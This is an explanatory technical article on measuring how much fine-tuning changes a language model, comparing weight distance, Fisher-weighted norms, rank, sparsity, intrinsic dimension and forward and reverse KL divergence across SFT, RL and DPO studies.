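# The size of fine-tuning updates as a measure of training pressure: weight distance, rank, sparsity and KL divergence

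## Fine-tuning, training pressure and the size of an update

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A developer trains the model on a smaller, more targeted set of data so that it answers questions, follows instructions or solves more mathematics problems. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference by comparing how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has not been fine-tuned, gives George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been fine-tuned extensively, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

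Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, and researchers measure the size of this change in several ways. They often use it to gauge how strong the training pressure was or how much the model's behaviour changed, but it may be a poor measure of both.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

The numbers in question are the weights. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, has about half a billion of them, mostly arranged in rectangular matrices by which the model multiplies its internal representation of a text. Together the weights, written θ, fix what the model computes. Given some text, it produces a score for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write a response, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole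 response y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the model's output distribution.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step the software computes a loss, a number that falls as the outputs improve by some chosen standard. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate scales the move. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning stage being measured, so it may already be a fine-tuned model. The update, Δθ, is the tuned weights minus the base weights.

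Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses written by people or other models. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A token with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, while one with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, so the gradient pushes the model most strongly towards text that it was unlikely to produce by itself.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model has no example to copy. Instead, it writes several responses, a reward function scores them, and the training step raises the probability of those that scored above average. The reward can come from a second model trained on human preferences or, in RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that the training text comes from the current model, whereas SFT usually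 uses text from an outside source. Lambert adds that SFT updates the model token by token, while RL from human feedback tunes whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

Two methods come up often. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, while limiting how much a single update can gain from changing any one probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains without sampling, on a fixed set of response pairs in which one response is marked as better. Each step raises the probability of the better response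 relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model being trained currently ranks the wrong way round.

### Pressure, displacement and behavioural change

"How much did training do to this model?" can mean three things. The first is the pressure applied, which depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the strength of the reward. The second is displacement, the distance between the starting model and the final one, in weights or in output probabilities. The third is the change in behaviour, as seen in task scores or in how often the model displays some trait. These are easy to confuse because a heavily trained model is usually far from its base and usually behaves differently.

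Training pressure, measured by the number of steps, can be enormous while the model's weights and behaviour barely change. Suppose a developer uses GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt, to train a model that already does what the reward favours. If 8 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1. If 15 are correct, each correct response has an advantage of about +0.26 and the wrong one about −3.9. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient. The developer can run ten thousand such steps at any learning rate, and the model's weights and behaviour will hardly change.

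*DAPO* (2025), a report on an RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes this effect in training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with 16 responses to each prompt. The number of prompts with perfect accuracy kept rising during training, so a shrinking part of each batch provided any signal. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same contraction in the advantages, most of which drift towards zero while a few remaining failures have large negative values. To counter this, DAPO discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step to the system's other changes raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50 points. Because of this filtering, one step of DAPO applies a different amount of pressure from one step of plain GRPO, even at the same learning rate.

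A model that RL barely changes may still perform badly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the term "silent group" for any set of samples that all receive the same reward, whether every answer is right or every answer is wrong. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version for the plain expected-reward objective. The gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3, whatever the average reward. The constant depends on the response length and on how sensitive the model's scores are to its weights. In experiments with GPT-2 and T5-base, which are now small and old models, they found that three of seven text-generation datasets contained many prompts with almost no spread in reward and plenty of room to improve.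 RL did little for those prompts. SFT does not have this limitation, since its gradient need not vanish until its loss is near the minimum.

Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a batch in which every prompt gives a weak signal can still produce a step of ordinary length. Razin and colleagues, who used Adam in all their experiments, point out that it cannot restore the contribution of prompts with little or no signal relative to the others.

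Two fine-tuning runs can also have the same training pressure, counted in steps, and the same displacement, yet produce different behaviour. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) ran DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the run as a control after swapping the better and worse labels in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no net preference to learn. Both runs took about 570 steps and moved the weights by the same distance, 1.37. On about 190 held-out pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time (74% with another random seed) and the control 51%, which is chance. The result comes from one very small model with fairly weak preference learning.

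"Training pressure" is still an informal notion with no agreed unit. The obvious candidate, steps times learning rate, fails on the silent groups. The useful question is which measurable quantity is the best proxy for training pressure.

### The measures

Weight distance is the length of the update, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is often given as a percentage of the length of the weights themselves. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages, Altaf found that SFT moved the weights by 9.8% of their length, while the later DPO and RL stages each moved them by less than 0.5%. Plain distance counts every weight equally, regardless of how much the outputs depend on it. Weighting by Fisher information corrects for this.

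The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning is the smallest number of random directions in weight space that training can be restricted to while still reaching a set share, usually 90%, of the performance of full fine-tuning. It describes a model and a task more than any one update.

Rank is the number of independent directions in the update to a single weight matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) caps this rank before training by writing each matrix's update as the product of two thin matrices.

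Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after fine-tuning. It can be very high after RL, partly because common number formats round away very small changes.

An update's size in bits is the storage needed to rebuild the tuned model from the base model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reviews work that compressed updates to about one bit per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is still close to a gigabyte.

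Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the output distributions of the two models rather than their weights. Researchers have used it as a penalty during RL, as a measure of how far optimisation has gone, and as a predictor of forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so each comparison of two models has two values. For a single next-token distribution over tokens v:

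$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{tuned}) = \sum_v p_{\text{base}}(v) \ln \frac{p_{\text{base}}(v)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}$$

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{base}) = \sum_v p_{\text{tuned}}(v) \ln \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Both values are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose that a model can open its reply with only three tokens, and that fine-tuning has made it more agreeable:

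| Next token | Base | Tuned | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.243 | 0.365 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.361 | −0.108 |
| Perhaps | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.230 | −0.023 |
| Total (nats) | | | 0.348 | 0.234 |

The totals differ because each direction weights the log-ratios by a different model's probabilities. Forward KL uses the base model's, so it is large when the tuned model has dropped something the base model used to do. Reverse KL uses the tuned model's, so it is large when the tuned model often does something the base model seldom did. A reported KL is therefore hard to interpret without its direction. For example, if fine-tuning had instead cut "Perhaps" to 0.0001 and moved the lost probability to "Sure", forward KL would rise sharply to 0.80, while reverse KL would rise only slightly, to 0.27.

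### One token or a whole response

The table covers one position. A response has hundreds, and the chain rule for KL divergence connects the two levels. For the reverse direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p_{\text{tuned}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

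The sequence-level (whole-response) KL is the sum of the next-token KLs between the tuned model and its base at each position in a response written by the tuned model, averaged over many responses. A token-level KL is the value at one position or, more often, the mean over positions. A mean of 0.01 nats per token is a small difference at each token, but it adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, so a typical response is about 150 times as probable under the tuned model as under the base. Longer responses raise the whole-response KL even if the difference at each token stays the same.

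The chain rule also requires the partial responses to come from the model on the left of the ‖ sign, which is the tuned model for reverse KL and the base model for forward KL. Researchers often run both models over a fixed set of documents instead and average the next-token KL there, which takes less compute. That average is a useful measure, but it is not the whole-response KL in either direction, and it can miss a change that appears only in text the tuned model writes.

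Training objectives also differ in how they penalize KL divergence. The RL objective that Rafailov and colleagues start from subtracts β times the whole-response reverse KL from the reward, where β is a constant the developer chooses. GRPO, as *DAPO* describes it, averages a per-token penalty over the length of the response, so the same β constrains the model much less on a long response. *DAPO* itself drops the penalty, on the ground that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway.

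Nobody can sum over every possible response, so whole-response KL is an estimate from samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* warns that the simplest estimator is right on average but very noisy, and can even be negative. The three-token example shows why, since a token drawn from the tuned model has a log-ratio of +0.41 nine times in ten, and −1.20 or −2.30 the rest of the time.

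### Why the size of an update matters for alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and much of it is done through fine-tuning. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from its original training, and fine-tuning mostly selects a style of answer. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the usual support for this hypothesis, which is that a thousand or so examples can be enough to produce a well-behaved assistant and that the tuned model's probabilities shift mainly on stylistic tokens. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after post-training and found that the effective rank of the weight matrices, a graded count of the directions each matrix uses, had barely changed. They took this as new evidence that post-training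 is superficial.

It matters whether that kind of inference is sound. If a small update means a shallow change, then dispositions the base model picked up from its training text may persist beneath the new behaviour, including those the developer meant to remove. By the same reasoning, a small update from training on a narrow skill would be reassuring, because it would suggest that the training left a well-behaved model's character unchanged.

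Altaf tested this directly on Qwen3-0.6B by adding a random update to the base model, matched in size to the real post-training update in each matrix. The random update changed the effective rank of the weights by only about 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update changed the effective rank even less, by 0.13%, and produced an assistant that scores 64.5%. The five-point gain is not a clean comparison, because the assistant was given a chat prompt and the base model was given worked examples. Altaf concludes only that an unchanged effective rank cannot show whether post-training is deep or shallow. The test covers one small model and one task, and training does not move weights in random directions. Still, the result makes it hard to treat an update as harmless or shallow just because it is small.

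## How far the weights move, and what distance leaves out

Altaf's random updates had the same length as the real ones but did not have the same effect. Length is still the easiest measure to compute, because it requires only the two sets of weights and no prompts.

### Ways to measure the distance

The L1 norm of an update adds up the absolute changes to all the weights. The L2 norm is the length of the update as defined earlier:

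$$\|\Delta\theta\|_1 = \sum_i |\Delta\theta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\Delta\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta\theta_i^2}$$

Moving each of a million weights by 0.001 gives an L1 norm of 1,000 and an L2 norm of 1, while moving a single weight by 1 gives 1 on both. The L2 norm is therefore more sensitive than the L1 norm to a few large changes. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports such changes in EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that researchers trained on mathematics, saving copies during training. A moderate amount of SFT shifted the weights fairly smoothly, but too much moved a small subset very far from their base-model values.

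Both norms also grow with the size of the model. Altaf's DPO run on Qwen2.5-0.5B had an L2 distance of 1.37, which is about 0.00006 per weight if all half a billion weights moved by the same amount. The same shift per weight in a model 100 times larger would give a distance of 13.7. To compare models, researchers usually divide the distance by the norm of the original weights. For a single matrix W, this gives the relative Frobenius change, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖. The Frobenius norm is the L2 norm of a matrix's entries. Researchers compute the relative change for each matrix or layer, or for the whole model.

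A weight matrix W can move much further than the change in its length suggests. For example, an update at right angles to W and a tenth as long changes the length of W by only 0.5%. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compares the singular values of attention matrices before and after training. (A matrix stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, its singular vectors, and the singular values are the amounts of stretch.) The singular values barely changed after either SFT or RL. Their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the matrices kept almost exactly the same length. But the matrices had still moved, because their singular vectors had turned, the leading ones by 25 to 30 degrees.

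The spectral norm of ΔW is its largest singular value, which is the largest change the update can make to the matrix's output for an input of length 1. An update with a Frobenius norm of 1 has a spectral norm of 1 if it acts along a single direction, and 0.1 if it acts equally along 100. The Fisher-weighted norm, √(ΔθᵀFΔθ), scales each direction by how strongly the model's output probabilities depend on it. Computing this norm requires prompts as well as weights, and this section derives it later.

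### Distances after SFT and RL

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models separately with SFT and with RL, using the same dataset size and number of steps for both methods. They divided the summed absolute change in the weights by the summed absolute weights of the original and fine-tuned models together. This gives about half the relative L1 change, so the table below doubles their figures. It also includes Altaf's figures for OLMo 2 1B. The last two rows come from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, and cover the attention and feed-forward matrices.

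| Base model | Measure | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | relative L2 | 9.8% | under 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | relative L1 | 1.9% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | relative L1 | 0.69% | 0.29% |
| A 14B model, all weights trained, 200 steps | relative change | – | 0.11% |
| A 32B model, LoRA, 100 steps | relative change | – | 0.015–0.017% |

SFT moved the weights further than RL in every comparison, but the ratio varied widely. In Meng and colleagues' runs, it was 2.4 for the larger model and 7 for the smaller. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average L2 norm of 7.4 after SFT and about 0.03 after RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a ratio of roughly 250, but the two methods used different data and the learning rate was about three times higher for SFT. The ratio depends heavily on the training set-up, so it would be a mistake to quote any one of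 these numbers as the difference between SFT and RL.

The measured distance also depends on which model it is measured from. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) studied 12 sequences of post-training on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the RL updates were nearly perpendicular to the earlier SFT updates in the component they call rotation. If an SFT stage moves the weights by 9.8% and a perpendicular RL stage moves them by 0.5%, the total distance from the pretrained model is 9.81%, by Pythagoras's theorem. Measuring only from the pretrained model would therefore barely show the RL stage.

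### What sets the distance

Most of these differences start to make sense once one looks at how Adam takes a step. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and moves the weight by

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\eta \, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is the same at every step, m and √v have the same magnitude and the weight moves by η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays close to zero while v does not, and the steps are shorter. A step is therefore at most roughly η. The "roughly" allows for a sudden gradient after a long quiet spell, which at Adam's default settings can produce a step of about 3η.

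Under Adam, multiplying the whole loss by ten multiplies both m and √v by ten. The step depends on their ratio, so it stays the same. This makes distance a poor measure of training pressure, because how far the weights move depends instead on the learning rate, the number of steps and how consistently the gradient points in one direction.

Suppose every step moves a weight by η. After T steps in the same direction, the weight is ηT from its starting point. If the direction is random at each step, the weight follows a random walk, and its typical distance from the start is η√T. With η at one millionth and 10,000 steps, these distances are 0.01 and 0.0001, a hundredfold difference between two runs with identical settings. Doubling the number of steps doubles the first distance but increases the second by only 41%.

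Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using RL with a learning rate of one millionth and 16 weight updates per step, so 200 steps come to 3,200 updates. Over that many updates, steady drift would move a weight 0.0032 from its starting point, and a random walk would move it about 0.00006. If the weights in this model average about 0.02 in size, the 0.27% change in the table is about 0.00005 per weight. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the average weight size is an assumption. But a steady push on most of the weights would have moved them dozens of times further, so much of the measured distance could well be noise. Step counts can also mislead when comparing RL with SFT. If an SFT step contains one update and an RL step contains 16, the same number of steps gives RL 16 times as many updates.

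Altaf's control run supports the same conclusion. Its weights moved as far on scrambled preference labels as the main run's did on real ones. If the real preferences had pushed most weights steadily in one direction, the main run should have ended up further from its starting point.

*What Broke & Why* reports that no weight changed in either of its RL runs, counting a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. Adam's limit may also explain this result. At a learning rate of one millionth and one update per step, a weight can move by at most about 0.0002 in 200 steps. That is 1% of 0.02, a plausible standard deviation for a weight matrix, so with settings like these almost no weight could cross the threshold, whatever the reward.

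Zhu and colleagues offer one possible reason why RL gradients would be less consistent than SFT gradients. In GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero. The gradient of each response's log-probability is the group's average plus a remainder. The average is multiplied by the sum of the advantages, so it cancels, and only the differences between responses affect the weights. SFT has no such cancellation, so any direction that its examples have in common accumulates from step to step. The cancellation by itself makes the gradient smaller, which Adam would largely undo. It shortens the distance only if the remaining differences also vary in direction from batch to batch, which seems plausible but does not follow from the argument.

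With LoRA, Adam's limit applies to the entries of the two thin matrices rather than to the update itself. The distance also depends on the thin matrices' starting values and on a constant that scales their product. The two runs in *What Broke & Why* differ about sevenfold in relative change. One used LoRA on a 32B model for 100 steps and the other trained all the weights of a 14B model for 200 steps, so these two runs alone can't show how much of the gap is due to LoRA.

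### From weight distance to KL divergence

For small updates, a short derivation connects the distance in weights to the KL divergence in outputs. Write g for the gradient of ln p_θ(y), the log-probability of a response y, with respect to the weights. Expanding the tuned model's log-probability to second order around the base model gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}) \approx -\Delta\theta^\top \mathbb{E}[g] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 \ln p_\theta(y)\big]\, \Delta\theta$$

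where the averages are over responses from the base model. The first term is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

For the second term, differentiating the logarithm twice gives ∇² ln p = ∇²p/p − gg^⊤. The average of ∇²p/p is zero for the same reason as before, which leaves

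$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[g g^\top\big]$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over prompts as well as responses. Reverse KL gives the same expression, so the direction of the KL makes no difference when the update is small enough.

In a model with only two weights and F = diag(100, 0.01), the outputs are very sensitive to the first weight and hardly depend on the second. Moving the first weight by 0.01 gives a KL of ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005 nats, and moving the second by 1 gives ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 nats. The second update is a hundred times longer but changes the output distribution by the same amount. If each weight instead moves by 0.01 in a separate run, the two KLs differ by a factor of 10,000.

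An update of length L has a KL between ½λ_min L² and ½λ_max L², where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of F. Distance alone cannot narrow this range. An update in a random direction usually moves partly along the sensitive directions, and its expected KL is ½L² times the average eigenvalue. Training can avoid most of the sensitive directions, which would explain why Altaf's random updates did so much more damage than real updates of the same length.

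The same example shows a weak step in Zhu and colleagues' explanation of why RL updates are short. They cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which proves that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the successful solution closest to the base model in KL divergence. They then say that this closeness leads directly to small weight changes. But a KL of 0.005 nats is compatible with an update of length 0.01 or 1, so something else, such as the learning rate or gradient noise, must explain the short distance.

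Researchers had already found this problem in quantisation, the storage of weights at lower precision. Rounding every weight to the nearest available value moves the weights as little as possible. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, review several studies in which methods that chose the rounding by its effect on the loss or on each layer's output preserved a model's behaviour better. These methods did so even though they moved the weights further, and their advantage was especially clear at 3 or 4 bits per weight.

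Distance is no better at locating a change within a model. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions, in six sets from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each layer, they measured the relative Frobenius change and how far the layer's internal representations had shifted relative to those of the rest of the model. The two measures were unrelated, with a median rank correlation of −0.014. They also copied a block of layers from each reasoning model into the corresponding instruction-tuned version. Blocks chosen by the shift in representations gave higher average accuracy than equally wide blocks chosen by weight distance in all 18 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark.

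Parts of an update can also add to its length but contribute little to its effect. Qi and colleagues removed the part of each update that only rescales the base matrix's singular values. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved mathematics scores by at least a point, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its full score. This small change is not very surprising, because when the update to an r × r matrix is written in the base matrix's singular directions, the removed part has only r of the r² entries and would usually be a small fraction of the length. In the remaining stage, which trained a 1.5B Qwen model on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the score fell by 20.3 points and the model repeated itself, writing "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46.

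*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that deleting a random part of an SFT update left performance about the same, while deleting part of an RL update clearly hurt it.

### The same function with different weights

Distance has a further problem that would remain even if every output were equally sensitive to every weight. It depends on how the network is written down. A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so doubling its input doubles its output. For two matrices with a ReLU between them,

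$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}W_2\right)\mathrm{ReLU}(2W_1 x)$$

When a model multiplies two weight matrices together, doubling the first and halving the second leaves its function unchanged. If both matrices start with length 1, the weights move by √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, or 79% of their original combined length, but the KL divergence between the original and rescaled models is zero on every prompt.

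Most current language models use other activation functions, but they have a similar symmetry. In the feed-forward layers of Llama and Qwen models, the output of one matrix (the "up" projection) is multiplied by the output of a gate and then passed to another matrix (the "down" projection), with no activation function applied to it. Doubling the up projection and halving the down projection therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged.

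This symmetry affects the measured distance of an ordinary update, even though fine-tuning does not normally rescale layers like this and the base and tuned models share the same layout. In the rescaled network, a change to W₁ must be twice as large to have its original effect, and a change to W₂ half as large. Two developers could therefore start from functionally identical base models, make the same change in behaviour and report different distances. The relative change in each matrix would be the same for both, because ΔW and W scale together, but a figure for the whole model or for a layer with several matrices would differ.

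### What Fisher weighting repairs

The Fisher-weighted norm corrects for both problems when the update is small. It gives more weight to sensitive directions. Doubling a weight and all changes to it also leaves ΔθᵀFΔθ the same, because the corresponding gradients halve.

The correction can fail for large updates, as a toy network with one input and two weights shows. Let the output be w₂·ReLU(w₁x), with x, w₁ and w₂ all equal to 1. Raising w₁ by 1% and dividing w₂ by 1.01 leaves the output unchanged, and the Fisher-weighted norm is correctly close to zero. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ also leaves the output unchanged, but the norm is well above zero. This is because F reflects only the slopes at the starting point, and a linear estimate from those slopes is that raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 0.5 would raise the output by 0.5. The norm can also understate the effect of a large update, since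 directions that were flat at the base model may become steep further away.

Computing F in full is infeasible for a language model because F has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ entries for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A common shortcut is to keep only the diagonal, which treats the effect of each weight as independent of the others. In the toy network, the effects of w₁ and w₂ cancel, but the diagonal doesn't include this cancellation, so the squared norm of the 1% rescaling is about 20,000 times larger with the diagonal than with the full matrix.

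For a single known update, ΔθᵀFΔθ can be estimated without computing the full matrix F. It equals the average of (gᵀΔθ)², where g is the gradient for one sampled response, so it is enough to sample some responses, take the dot product of each gradient with the update, and average the squares.

The choice of prompts is harder to fix. F is an average over some set of prompts, and a direction that affects only French text will look insensitive if all the prompts are in English. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested Fisher weighting as a predictor of forgetting, they computed F on inputs from the old task, because that was the ability at risk. The weighted measure predicted forgetting better than the plain L1 norm but much less well than KL divergence. Their network was a small image classifier with one known old task, whereas a language model has an open-ended range of earlier abilities that no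 set of prompts fully covers.

Anyone with both models and a set of prompts can also measure the KL divergence directly, even if the update is large. The Fisher approximation is more useful during training, when a developer wants to restrain the weights that matter most. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method for reducing forgetting, does this by penalising changes to each weight according to its importance for earlier tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues note that it can be seen as an approximate way of keeping the KL divergence low.

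## How few directions fine-tuning needs

Weight distance includes every change to the weights, whether or not the task required it. Intrinsic dimension is the number of random directions that training needs, regardless of how far the weights move.

### Training inside a random slice

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the method on small networks trained from scratch. For a network with D weights, the researcher freezes the starting weights θ₀, draws a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, each of length 1, and freezes that too. Training then adjusts only a list of d numbers, z, which determines all the weights:

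$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

The list z starts at zero, so training begins at θ₀. Changing one number in z moves all D weights along one random direction, and the d directions define a flat slice through weight space. The researcher repeats the training with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of its performance when all weights are free to move, and that value of d is the intrinsic dimension.

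A network with 199,210 weights could be trained to recognise handwritten digits by adjusting only 750 numbers, its intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues then trained 20 versions of the network with different widths and depths. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the performance threshold. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one 280,000-weight network needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to reach 90% of the score of an older, weaker design, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own best score. Li and colleagues chose 90% because the number needed to match full performance varied widely and could be nearly as large as the network's total number of weights.

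### Counting constraints

A toy problem from the same work explains why such small numbers are possible. It has 1,000 weights and 10 constraints: the first hundred weights must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. This can be written as Aθ = b, where A has 10 rows and 1,000 columns. The solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions. Inside a random slice, the constraints become

$$(AP)\,z = b - A\theta_0$$

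which is ten equations in d unknowns. If d is 10, AP is a random 10 × 10 matrix. Such a matrix is invertible with probability 1, so the slice contains exactly one solution. If d is 9, there are more equations than unknowns, and the chance that a random slice contains a solution is zero. The same thing happens in three dimensions, where a random plane meets a given line but a random line misses it.

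*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any flat set of solutions. Real networks have curved solution sets, which a slice can miss even when it has enough dimensions. The paper's strict definition of intrinsic dimension requires the slice to meet the solution set with probability 1. If the solution set is bounded, this definition gives the full number of weights, so any practical measurement needs some tolerance, such as the 90% threshold.

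Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent constraints a task imposes. When Li and colleagues gave the 50,000 images of digits random labels, which a network can only memorise, the intrinsic dimension rose from 750 to 190,000.

Intrinsic dimension is a candidate measure of training pressure because it counts the separate requirements that training imposes. It also avoids one of the problems with weight distance. Araya and colleagues proved that, under their definition, intrinsic dimension stays the same after an invertible linear change of the weights, such as doubling one matrix and halving the next.

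However, intrinsic dimension does not measure how much training remains. Suppose the starting weights in the toy problem already satisfy nine of the ten constraints. A random slice still needs ten dimensions, because a random step that fixes the tenth constraint disturbs the other nine. Conversely, under the 90% threshold, a base model that already scores 90% of what full fine-tuning would reach has an intrinsic dimension of zero, even if the last 10% is hard to learn.

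### Few directions can mean a long distance

The solution inside a slice is usually much further from the starting point than the nearest solution overall. In the toy problem, the shortest route to a solution runs along the directions that the ten constraints depend on. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions typically has only about 2% of its length along any one of these, so training has to go much further along it to get the same effect. The distances can be worked out exactly for this problem:

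| Dimensions of the random slice | Typical distance to the nearest solution in the slice, relative to the nearest solution anywhere |
|---|---|
| 9 | no solution |
| 10 | 47 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

The slice with the fewest workable dimensions therefore needs the longest update. For a slice with just enough dimensions, the ratio also grows with the square root of the number of weights. These figures come from a linear problem, and a real network would not follow them exactly over such distances. Still, they show why a low intrinsic dimension does not mean that the weights need to move only a short distance.

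### Pretrained language models

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to fine-tuning, with a pretrained model as θ₀. It used BERT and RoBERTa, which are old and very small by today's standards, on sentence classification tasks.

Even for these models, P was too big to store. RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so a matrix with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes. The experiments instead used the Fastfood transform, which multiplies z by a series of simple matrices that flip signs, shuffle entries, rescale them and mix them together. Their product is close to a random matrix, but the full matrix never has to be stored.

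They also tried a structure-aware version, which spends one of the d numbers on each layer:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i\,(Pz)_i$$

Here λᵢ scales the whole update to layer i, so training can move some layers more than others.

One of the tasks, MRPC, is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it has about 3,700 training examples. RoBERTa-Large reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance with 207 numbers, or 322 without the layer scales. BERT-Base, a smaller and weaker model, needed 1,608 with the layer scales. QQP, a similar task with about 363,000 pairs of questions, has roughly a hundred times as much data, but RoBERTa-Large needed 774 numbers for it, less than four times as many as for MRPC.

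Pretraining also lowered the intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout, although pretraining did not include the tasks. Among published models, those with more weights also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions on MRPC.

Intrinsic dimension depends on both the task and the base model, so it cannot be used to compare the pressure of two training runs that start from different models. BERT-Base needed nearly eight times as many directions as RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, although the training examples were the same. A likely reason is that a better model can get many examples right with a single adjustment, so the examples impose fewer independent constraints on it.

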